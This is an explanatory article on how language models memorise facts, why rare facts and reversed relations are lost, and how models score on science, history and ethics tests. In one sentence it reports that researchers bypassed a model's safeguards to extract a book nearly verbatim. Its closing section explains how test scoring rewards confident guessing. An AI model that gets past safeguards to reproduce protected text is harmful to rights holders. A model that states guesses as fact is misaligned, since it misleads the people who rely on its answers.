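A model retains a fact from its training corpus only if training on that fact changed the parameters enough and later training didn't undo the change.

### From a sentence to a change in the parameters

Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "In 1935 Reginald Mungomery collected cane toads in Hawaii." The model uses the words before "Hawaii" to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Early in training, "Hawaii" might get a probability of 0.01.

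The aim of training is to lower the loss, which is the average error over a stretch of text:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_θ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

In this formula, θ stands for all the model's parameters, N is the number of tokens in the text, and xₜ is the token at position t. p_θ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to that token based on the tokens before it, and Σ means the sum of the logarithms over all N positions. The loss would be zero only if the model predicted every token with certainty, which is impossible for real text.

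The program then changes the parameters:

θ_new = θ_old − η × ∇L(θ_old)

The gradient, ∇L, contains one number for each parameter, which gives how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient times the learning rate, η, a small number that developers choose, moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, the program computes the gradient from a batch of passages at each step, because using the whole corpus would take far too long.

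The worse the model's prediction of a token, the more that token changes the parameters. With the softmax, the slope of the error with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the model gave "Hawaii" a probability of 0.01, the slope is −0.99, and the training step raises its score strongly. Once the probability has reached 0.99, the slope is −0.01, and the sentence has almost no further effect. For each wrong token, the slope equals that token's own probability, so the step that raises the score of "Hawaii" also lowers the score of "Queensland" if the model had given "Queensland" a substantial probability.

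The parameters that this step adjusted to favour "Hawaii" also help to predict countless other sentences, so the fact isn't stored separately, and the next batches change those parameters again. Training reinforces a fact that keeps coming up whenever the model's prediction of it has worsened, but a fact that comes up only once may fade.

### Why rewording matters

Nobody can list all the facts in a web corpus, so measuring how much a model has stored from real text is hard. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and a work city determined by the employer. Software turned these details into short biographies, using 50 sentence templates for each type of detail. The researchers trained models from scratch on the biographies, so all the models'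 stored knowledge came from that text.

They counted this knowledge in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. There were 200 possible birth cities, so knowing someone's birth city amounts to log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. All the details of one person, apart from the name, come to about 47.6 bits.

In one version of the experiment, the model read a single fixed biography of each person 1,000 times. In another, it read about each person 1,000 times, with newly assembled wording each time. The models stored roughly the same amount of information in both cases. However, Allen-Zhu and Li had found in earlier work that a model trained on single fixed biographies can recite them word for word and still answer nearly none of the questions about them, even after further training on how to answer such questions, while models trained on varied biographies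 can answer them.

A likely reason is that if the birth city always follows the same twenty words, the model can predict it from those words without connecting it to the person. When the wording and order keep changing, only the name reliably predicts the city, and a question about where the person was born also includes the name.

This complicates the argument that an AI will know whatever people have written. Suppose an engineer's report explains why a dam failed, and two hundred websites copy it word for word. The report will look well represented in the corpus, but a model may still do better on questions about a less important event that fifty people have described in their own words.

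### How much the parameters can hold

With 1,000 exposures to each fact, Allen-Zhu and Li's best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models from 1 million to 500 million parameters, for datasets of 10,000 to 10 million people, and for different network designs. Models without feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, stored nearly as much. Attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, can therefore hold facts too, though researchers had often assumed that facts are mostly in the feed-forward layers.

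After training, a computer can store the parameters somewhat less precisely with little loss of capacity. Rounding them from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits cut the capacity by more than half.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, from text that contained no facts. They trained models on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random sequence has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. Each sequence contains 64 × log₂ 2,048, or 704 bits. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off, and they took that level as its capacity.

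Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the invented facts, although their models also had to use some parameters to learn English sentences. Morris and colleagues counted everything, and their sequences contained no language to learn. The lower of the two figures is therefore probably the better guide to factual knowledge.

At these rates, a model with a trillion parameters would hold between 250 and 450 gigabytes:

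10¹² parameters × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 250 gigabytes

10¹² parameters × 3.6 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 450 gigabytes

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the newsletter issue *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier*. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3, takes up about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. On this comparison, a model the size of Kimi K3 trained on that corpus could store less than 1 per cent of it.

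The comparison is unfair because 60 terabytes is the size of the raw text, not of the information in it. Text is highly predictable, so a good predictor can compress it. A token to which a model gives probability p can be written in −log₂ p bits, so one with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit. If a model's average error on web text is 2, a plausible figure, each token takes 2 ÷ ln 2, or about 2.9 bits, and the corpus shrinks to about 5.4 terabytes. Morris and colleagues give around 7 terabytes for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which makes sense only for compressed text. Measured by compressed size, the model could hold roughly 5 to 8 per cent of the corpus.

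| | Size |
|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens as raw text | 60 terabytes |
| The same text, compressed by a good language model | about 5.4 terabytes |
| Capacity of a trillion parameters at 3.6 bits each | 450 gigabytes |
| Capacity of a trillion parameters at 2 bits each | 250 gigabytes |
| Facts in English Wikipedia and English textbooks | under 1.75 gigabytes |

Even the 5.4 terabytes is mostly wording, since it includes everything needed to reproduce each sentence exactly. Facts take up far less room. The last row is a rough estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li. They put English Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words and English textbooks at fewer than 16 billion, not counting overlaps, and believe the two together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would have room for all of it, and a trillion-parameter model for more than 140 times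 as much.

These estimates are long extrapolations. Allen-Zhu and Li's largest model had half a billion parameters, so applying their rate to a trillion means assuming it holds over a 2,000-fold increase. Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They also trained a model with 1.5 billion, but used it to test whether an outsider can tell that a passage was in the training data. Still, the margin is large enough that if the biggest models are missing facts from an encyclopaedia, lack of room is probably not the reason.

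### Why rare facts get lost

The number of times a fact appears during training matters more. When Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the exposures per fact from 1,000 to 100, stored knowledge fell from about 2 bits per parameter to about 1. They had trained these models only on biographies, whereas a web corpus also contains advertisements, chatter and boilerplate, so they then added seven tokens of junk text for every useful one. This cut capacity by a factor of 20 for facts with 100 exposures, but by a factor of only 1.3 for facts with 1,000.

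So junk has little effect on a model's capacity to store common facts, but it greatly reduces the capacity for rarer ones. If the same rates applied to a trillion-parameter model, junk would cut its capacity for facts with 100 exposures from 125 gigabytes to about 6.

A simple remedy is to label the useful texts. When Allen-Zhu and Li put the same marker in front of each one, much as a web page comes with its site's name, the 20-fold loss fell to a twofold one. The training data didn't explain the marker, but the model learned during training to favor storing the texts that carried it. A developer can do this for Wikipedia. It is harder to do for the one reliable report on an obscure website, because someone first has to know that the report is reliable.

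These experiments filled the models to their limits, so a large model with room to spare can probably retain a fact after fewer than a hundred mentions. But in most languages and subjects, a few things come up constantly and a great many hardly ever come up, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Most of the different facts in a corpus of any size are therefore mentioned only rarely.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text with all duplicates removed. When the dataset was small, the models memorised individual passages. Once it exceeded their capacity, they memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting text they had never seen. One explanation is that a model without room for every passage has to store what many passages have in common. A model may therefore lose most individual cases of people introducing a foreign predator but keep a sound general idea of what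 happens when they do.

### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

The experiments so far used invented data and small models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested real models with 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Bojie Li is the chief scientist of Pine AI, a company that makes AI assistants, and is not the Li who worked on the invented biographies. The paper is a single-author preprint that he wrote largely with an AI coding agent. He posted it in April 2026 and later revised it.

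Most of the questions ask for facts that nobody could deduce, such as the year a museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li used six existing models to sort the questions into tiers by difficulty. For example, a question belongs in the third tier if a model with 32 billion parameters answered it correctly and one with 7.6 billion did not. The seventh tier contains the questions that none of the six models answered correctly.

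He then compared accuracy with size in 93 open models, whose parameter counts are public and range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion. Accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, gaining about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Size alone accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in scores. On the fitted line, a trillion-parameter model scores about 72 per cent. If the trend continued, a ten-trillion-parameter model would score about 88 per cent.

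Li also compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given model size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a reasoning test made up of hard science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month. Scores on Li's factual questions rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over nearly three years, developers found ways to get much more reasoning out of a given number of parameters, but recall of obscure facts did not measurably improve.

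The first version of the paper had serious faults. In *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis and found that the code did not score models the way the paper described, and that about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, often because two researchers shared a name. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of the largest commercial models from around 10 trillion to around 1.5 trillion parameters. Li replied that his agents had produced the work in about four days and that he had known it was premature. His revision removes 89 faulty questions and gives wide ranges instead of single figures.

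Sturb and LawrenceC tested the result about time with separate allowances for each company and each model family, with both scoring methods, and without the models that had defined the tiers. Recall at a given size did not improve noticeably over time in any of these tests.

Li attributes this to information theory, since a founding year can't be derived from anything else and so takes up a fixed number of bits. That is true but doesn't fully explain the result, because these models seem to be far from full. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters can store everything in English Wikipedia. Yet the 7.6-billion-parameter model that Li used to sort the questions failed, by construction, every question in the third tier, and many of those concern places and institutions important enough to have Wikipedia pages. Developers may also have little reason to train their models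 on the founding years of provincial museums. The flat line is probably due as much to how rarely the training text mentions such facts as to any limit on storage.

Li's own analysis of what models know supports the same conclusion. For the most prominent places and institutions in his set, models answered 73 per cent of questions about names correctly, but only 47 per cent of questions about founding years. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30 and 26 per cent. Fame had helped models learn names much more than dates. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them give the year it opened. Models also did better on the founding years of academic journals than on those of similarly prominent towns. Li suggests that a town's date often appears only in the history section of its encyclopaedia page.

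So each fact has to appear often enough in its own right. People often retell the dramatic outcome of a decision, like the cane toads, and leave the measurements, like the sugar yields, in a technical report.

Even so, newer models can recall more detail. For three years Li and his colleagues asked each new model about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly listed nineteen challenges from 2023. By April 2026 several models could name challenges from multiple years.

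### Facts learned in one direction

A language model trained on the fact that Daphne Barrington directed the film *A Journey Through Time* often cannot say who directed the film, though a person who learned the same fact could. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the researchers had GPT-4 invent celebrities and descriptions, then paired them at random so that the facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data. For some pairs, the training sentences always put the name first, and for others they always put the description first. When a prompt began with the part that had come second in training, the model was no more likely to produce the right answer than a random one.

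The same thing happens with real people. In their post *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, the researchers described asking GPT-4 to name Tom Cruise's mother, who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. They found many celebrities whose parent GPT-4 named correctly, but whom it did not name correctly when asked for the parent's child. They suggested that web text usually mentions the celebrity before the parent.

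The way training works helps explain this. When a model reads "Alice's husband is Bob", the correction raises the score of "Bob" after "Alice's husband is", but it doesn't have to raise the score of "Alice" after "Bob's wife is". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a very simple network with a single layer, trained only on the "husband" sentences, gives every possible wife of Bob exactly the same score.

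*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B", so a swapped sentence is not always a fair test. The proper test is whether the model can state the inverse relation. If A is B's parent, for example, it should be able to say that B is A's child.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the reversal curse persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, since many facts appear so rarely that they may never appear in both orders. To address this, they train on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but the names left intact. This helps, but it doubles the text to process.

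Ma and colleagues found a method that requires fewer resources. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, which contain no information about anyone's marriage. A model with a billion parameters then answered half of the reversed questions correctly, up from almost none. Other researchers have had success with kinds of training in which the model fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap.

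Such remedies improve the answers but may not give the model a single, connected fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied models trained to fill in missing words and found that they answer a reversed question correctly only if training has made them predict the entity the question asks for. Their measurements suggest that the model then stores the forward and backward versions as two separate entries. Ma and colleagues' method fits this account, because "The name of Alice is Alice" makes the model predict "Alice".

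As of 2026, ordinary training still produces the reversal curse, and researchers can reduce it but not reliably remove it. It rarely shows with well-known facts, because people have stated them in both orders. It also applies only to stored facts, since a model can usually reverse a fact that appears in its context window.

This could matter for foreseeing consequences. A report on an accident usually begins with the damage and then gives the cause, as in "the deaths of the lizards were due to the release of the toads". Someone planning to release an animal starts from the action and needs to know its effects. If the only reports on a rare kind of accident run from damage to cause, a model may have stored them in the direction less useful to a planner. This is a guess, because the experiments used names, descriptions and family relations rather than causes and effects.

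### Facts a model holds but does not produce

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have the fact stored in its parameters. Some models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this sometimes brings up facts that they miss when they answer directly. Li compared 30 models with and without this feature. Reasoning first improved accuracy in 18 of them. The average gain across all 30 was only 2.3 percentage points, but for a few models the difference was large. On questions in the sixth tier, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 16.5 per cent when it answered directly and 46.4 per cent when it reasoned first. Its parameters were the same both times, so most of the extra correct answers must already have been stored in them.

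The benefit was largest for moderately obscure questions and disappeared in the seventh tier. Reasoning can help a model recall a weakly stored fact, for instance by having it recall related people and places first, but it can't recover a fact that training never stored.

Post-training can also hide facts. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 72.6 per cent of Li's questions correctly, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, answered only 51.1 per cent correctly. On the fifth tier, the older model declined to answer 15 per cent of the questions and the newer one 85 per cent. Li thinks the newer model probably still had many of the facts but had become more cautious about answering when it might be wrong, though he can't prove this from the answers alone. Such caution is often better for users than a confident made-up answer, but it means that a recall test gives only a lower limit on what a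 model has stored.

### Whole books, word for word

Models that fail to retain the opening date of a famous bridge can still recite entire novels. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel and *1984* almost completely, but that the largest models they tested had not memorised most books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested commercial systems in *Extracting books from production language models*. After bypassing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, they got it to reproduce about 96 per cent of a book nearly word for word.

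A large model has room to store a few books this way. The first Harry Potter novel has about 77,000 words, or roughly 100,000 tokens. At 2.9 bits per token and 3.6 bits per parameter, storing it would take only about 80,000 of the 70 billion parameters in Llama 3.1 70B. But the 17 trillion tokens in all the books Google counted in 2010 would fill nearly 14 trillion parameters.

Repetition probably determines which books a model memorises. Pirated copies, extracts and quotations of a famous novel appear all over the web, so a model may train on the same sentences hundreds of times. When Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates and made the dataset large enough, their models could complete passages from the training data no more often than passages that were not in it. The few passages the models did complete were easy to guess.

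A model's ability to recite a book is also poor evidence that it understands the book. The invented biographies showed that a model can store a text perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it. This could happen with an operating manual that many websites host in identical copies and nobody discusses. It is hardly a concern for Harry Potter, because readers have discussed the plot in many different wordings.

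### Fast by the clock, slow by the page

People who expect AI to know nearly everything often add that it learns quickly, which is true when measured in elapsed time. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 85,000 years to read them. Developers train a model on that much text in a few months by dividing the work among thousands of chips.

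The same process needs a very large amount of text. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition for training models on small corpora, sets an upper limit of 100 million words because a child has heard roughly that many by the age of thirteen. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is more than 100,000 times as large. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, because a child also sees and touches things and gets answers to questions. The models also learn far more subjects than a thirteen-year-old knows, such as organic chemistry, Portuguese and tax law. But the child has learned to speak from a tiny fraction as many words, and can often remember a new fact after hearing it once and recall it whichever way round the question is asked.

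The difference between processing a text and remembering it matters most when little has been written on a subject. A model can process the first three reports of a new pesticide's side effects in well under a second. But if nothing else has been written about them, the model's training corpus will contain only a few relevant sentences among trillions of others, and a farmer who has read one of the reports may remember more of it than the model does.

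## How well models know science, history and ethics

To foresee what a new predator will do, an agent needs some knowledge of biology, of how similar schemes turned out, and of what the people affected would object to. Researchers have tested models in all these fields. The best models now answer nearly every question correctly on one of the hardest science exams. Their history scores range from over 95 to under 30 out of 100, depending on how specialised the questions are. People rate their moral advice about as highly as a professional ethicist's. But models often give a wrong answer when they could have answered "I don't know".

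### Science exams

GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets 25 per cent. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got only 34 per cent right, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. People with a doctorate in the field, or working towards one, got 65 per cent. GPQA Diamond is a harder subset of 198 questions that two specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong.

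Here is an easier, invented question of this type. A chemist treats (R)-2-bromobutane with sodium azide, then adds hydrogen over a palladium catalyst. Which of four products does she get? She gets (S)-butan-2-amine. The azide attacks from the side opposite the bromine, which reverses the arrangement around the carbon atom, and the hydrogen then turns the azide into an amine without changing that arrangement. This exact sequence may not appear on any web page, but someone who knows both reactions can combine them to find the answer.

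GPT-4 scored 39 per cent on GPQA Diamond when the test came out. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, now ranks GPT-6 Astra first, at 96.3 per cent, on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page. LLM Reference, which collects results from elsewhere, lists 96.4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon in a run by Epoch AI in October 2026. The two newer models each missed about seven questions, so the test can no longer show which is better.

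The models' 96 per cent is not comparable with the specialists' 65 per cent, which is for all 448 questions. Diamond contains only questions that both specialists got right, so their score on it is 100 per cent by construction. The result shows that the best models can work through hard scientific problems that have a settled answer. It is weaker evidence about whether they would notice a problem that nobody had pointed out, because each question lists the correct answer among its options. The scientists who released the cane toad had no such list, and they overlooked the danger of its poison to native animals.

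Humanity's Last Exam is a broader test, with 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it with a large group of contributors because models were scoring above 90 per cent on popular older tests (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). The developers tried to filter out any question that existing models could answer, so the first scores were low "partially by design" (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Those scores were therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary science the models knew.

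The organisers also tried to remove questions that a search would answer. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, they looked for questions that a model got right with search tools and wrong without them, checked these by hand, and dropped the ones that were easy to find on the web.

Questions this obscure are hard to mark. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. If so, a scientist who answered every question correctly would score only about 70 per cent in those subjects, and a model could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key. Artificial Analysis now also offers a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning.

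### Contamination

Test questions often end up on the web, and from there in a training corpus. Researchers call this contamination. It inflates scores because a model can recite an answer that it could not have worked out. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and would get a share a of the others right by its own ability. Its score is then

score = c + (1 − c) × a

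Contamination distorts scores most on the hardest tests. If a fifth of the questions have leaked and the model gets all of those right, a real ability of 60 per cent becomes a score of 68 per cent. On a very hard test, where its real ability is 10 per cent, it scores 28 per cent, nearly three times as high.

The best way to check whether models have memorised a test's published questions is to keep other questions private and compare scores on the two sets. This is impossible for a test whose questions are all public. Artificial Analysis made the comparison for its test of factual knowledge, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Across 86 models in October 2026, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the published questions than on the private ones, so there is no sign that the models had memorised the published ones.

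Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, examined five tests of historical ability and found that performance fell sharply from contaminated to clean datasets, from Western to global history, and from multiple-choice to open questions. Because the tests can differ in all these ways at once, the comparison can't show how much of the drop is due to contamination. But it does explain why studies can disagree about whether models are expert or poor historians.

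### History around the world

The Seshat Global History Databank records what scholars know about past societies, mostly between the Neolithic and the Industrial Revolution. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues turned 36,000 of its entries, covering more than 600 societies, into multiple-choice questions for *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*. For each question, a model has to choose whether something, such as writing, was "present", "absent", "inferred present" or "inferred absent" in a particular society at a particular time. The "inferred" options are for cases where scholars have only indirect evidence.

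The correct answer is "present" for 47 per cent of the questions, so a program that always chose it would get nearly half of them right. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which measures the share of correct answers separately for each of the four options and averages the results. A program that always answers "present" then scores (100 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4, or 25 per cent.

In August 2024 GPT-4 Turbo did best of seven models, with a balanced accuracy of 46.0 per cent, and the small Llama 3.1 8B did worst, with 33.6 per cent. Distinguishing direct from indirect evidence was only part of the difficulty. On the questions whose answer was plainly "present" or "absent", the best model, GPT-4o, scored 63.2 per cent, where guessing would have scored 50. Yet GPT-4 Turbo had scored 95.8 per cent on a widely used test of high-school world history, so it knew the history that schools teach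 but fairly little of what specialists know about the rest of the world.

| Region | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Central and South Asia | 46.7% | 45.3% |
| North America | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| North Africa and West Asia | 46.1% | 43.8% |
| East and South-East Asia | 44.7% | 44.1% |
| Europe | 44.4% | 43.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6% | 40.8% |
| Oceania | 38.0% | 40.5% |

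The low scores for Oceania and Sub-Saharan Africa are what one would expect from a corpus that contains little about them, but it is surprising that the models score lower on Europe than on Latin America. Part of the reason may be that the databank's compilers worked mostly from English-language publications. Hauser and colleagues expect the test to get harder for Latin America, China, Japan and the Middle East as they add scholarship in other languages. The models may therefore do relatively well on Latin America partly because the test leaves out much of the non-English scholarship about it.

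The models also did better on older periods. GPT-4 Turbo scored 52.5 per cent for 1500 to 1000 BCE, 45.5 per cent for the first five centuries CE, and 38.7 per cent for the years after 1500. This seems surprising, because far more people have written about the recent past. Hauser and colleagues suggest that models perform well with the limited knowledge of early periods and less well with the complexity of later ones. For a very early society, a model can often get the answer from the date alone, since hardly any had coins or law courts. By 1700 some societies had them and others didn't, so the model needs information about the particular society.

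Hauser and colleagues did not give the questions to historians, so "expert-level" describes the material, and nobody knows what a historian would score outside her own specialism. The results are also old. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page still lists only seven models, and *Reasoning4Sciences*, a review published in June 2026, found that nobody had systematically tested reasoning models on historical tasks.

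### Newer history tests

Two later studies tested newer models and got very different results. One, *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026), gave eight models the history papers from Poland's 2023 to 2025 school-leaving exams. An experienced examiner checked the marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2 per cent, while the average pupil scored 44.1 per cent.

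Most of the models did worse on Polish history than on world history, by up to 10.8 percentage points, but for the top two the difference was negligible. The exam papers and their official answers are online, so they may have been in the models' training data. Trzoss and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because the models did worst on questions about communist Poland, which they could have memorised as easily as any others.

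The models' mistakes are more informative than their marks. One question gave pupils extracts from several documents and asked which document was the oldest. Most of the models recognised the documents but could not put them in order. On a similar question, six of the eight models ordered the sources by the dates of the events they described, not by when they were written. The difference matters for learning from precedents, because a 1935 newspaper article about the success of the cane toad is good evidence of what people believed at the time, but not of what the toad did.

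Models also tended to agree with a claim when the essay topic called for arguing against it. GPT-5.4 did so in two thirds of its attempts. Essays that argued the wrong side still averaged 14.68 points out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that argued the right one.

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses much more specialised questions. Historians wrote 400 of them about the examinations that selected China's officials for roughly 1,300 years. One question is how inspections at the entrance prevented cheating under the Qing dynasty. For each question, the historians listed the points a good answer should contain, about 27 on average, and gave more weight to points that required reasoning. An answer's score is the weighted share of these points that it contains, minus penalties for serious errors.

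The best of 18 models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, scored 28.1 out of 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.7, and GPT-5.2 scored 14.1 even when it reasoned first. Models were especially bad at handling conflicting accounts, where most met between 2 and 12 per cent of the criteria and the best met about 23 per cent. But they were good at writing essays in the style of an imperial candidate, and Qwen3-Max scored 87 on that task.

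These scores should be read with some caution. A short, correct answer can miss most of 27 points, so a score of 28 out of 100 doesn't mean that 72 per cent of what the model wrote was wrong. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, marked the answers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.77 with historians' scores, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 was also among the highest-scoring models.

The comparison with people is therefore more useful than the raw scores. Gao and colleagues also had about 20 history professors and doctoral students answer questions. The best models were competitive with them on historical reasoning and essays, but far behind historians with access to books at explaining terms and stating facts. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning has improved much faster than recall of obscure facts.

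Cohen, a historian who failed the history questions in Humanity's Last Exam, objects to the idea behind such exams that intelligence means giving correct answers to complicated questions. Much of a historian's work is deciding which questions to ask and which sources to believe. The Polish and Chinese tests cover some of this work, and the models did worst on it.

### Ethics

Suppose a family asks a doctor not to tell a patient that she is dying. A model can explain that Kant condemned lying even out of kindness, that a utilitarian would weigh the effects on everyone involved, and that in some cultures relatives expect to hear such news first. A grader could check these statements against reference books, as in a history exam. Deciding what the doctor should do is a different task, because it depends on facts about this patient, such as whether she has ever said she would want to know, and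 because there is no agreed answer to check against.

In a study described in Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*, 299 US adults compared moral evaluations by GPT-4 with evaluations by people, without knowing which was which. They rated GPT-4's as better on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. When later asked to identify the source, they did better than chance, possibly because GPT-4's answers seemed too good.

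Other studies compared models with a stronger human adviser, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist". Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, had GPT-4 answer dilemmas from the column. Online volunteers, business students and a panel of academics and clergy judged how useful the advice was. Their ratings of GPT-4's advice and Appiah's did not differ significantly, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *GPT as ethical advisor* (2024).

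Dillion, Mondal and colleagues repeated the comparison with the newer GPT-4o in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. Americans rated its advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the study used 50 dilemmas and 900 raters, who saw no significant difference in nuance.

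Some people attribute these results to how much the models have read. In Falk's *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*, the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff says models have a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations, because a person can read only so many books while a model "basically knows the Internet". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with some skepticism because the dilemmas are so difficult.

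Marcus has a point. The studies measured whether advice seemed good to readers, which favours fluent writers regardless of their judgement. Under the Polish exam's official marking guidelines, even essays that argued the wrong side got nearly full marks. Appiah's columns were also public, so the models may have learned from his answers unless the researchers chose dilemmas newer than the training data. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models don't understand what people find morally relevant, because the clergy and academics would probably have noticed if the models had missed the point of a dilemma.

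Research summarised in The Living Library's *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* found that models' evaluations could match human ones while relying on different criteria. The models tended to confuse how a text was written with how reliable it was. Such a model would do well on ordinary cases but could go wrong on an unusual one, where the wording doesn't indicate the right answer.

The studies are also culturally limited. The raters in two of them were Americans, and the columnist writes for an American newspaper. High ratings show that the advice suits American readers, but people in a village in Senegal might judge it differently.

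The training corpus probably has a similar bias, because so much of the web is in English. In *Where Are We?*, Adebara, Toyin and colleagues found that policies favouring foreign languages have left African languages with little data, and that models perform worse in them as a result. This finding is about language skills, so it is only indirect evidence about values. English text also includes work by Nigerian novelists and Indian judges, and many descriptions of other cultures by outsiders, so a model can know a good deal about what a community believes. But it will have seen far fewer examples of that community's members arguing among themselves about a hard case, and its sense of which answer is normal will tend to come from the people who write most.

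### Why models guess

A hallucination is a false statement that a model gives as fact. Pretraining is part of the cause. Suppose the corpus contains thousands of sentences of the form "she was born on 3 May", and someone asks the model for the birthday of a person the corpus doesn't mention. The best prediction gives every day of the year a probability of about 1 in 365, so whichever date the software picks is almost certainly wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues more generally that a model that predicts text well can be expected to hallucinate even under ideal conditions.

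In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extend this argument. They show that a pretrained model will make errors wherever it can't distinguish true statements from false ones, as often happens with facts that appear rarely in its training data. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know". But they argue that hallucinations persist because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". This gives developers who want high scores a reason to build models that guess.

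A small calculation shows the effect. If a model has a probability p of being right, and a wrong answer costs k points, then

expected score from guessing = p − k × (1 − p)

expected score from abstaining = 0

With no penalty, k is 0 and a guess adds p to the expected score, so guessing helps even when the chance of being right is one in a hundred. Guessing raises the expected score only if p is above 50 per cent when k is 1, and above 90 per cent when k is 9.

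Two hypothetical models can each answer 50 out of 100 questions correctly and have a 20 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One always guesses when it is unsure, and the other abstains.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with k = 0 | Score with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Abstains when unsure | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The models contain the same amount of knowledge, but the ordinary score ranks the model that guesses highest. If an agent acts on the answers, that model is much more dangerous, because 40 of its 100 statements are false and nothing marks them as false.

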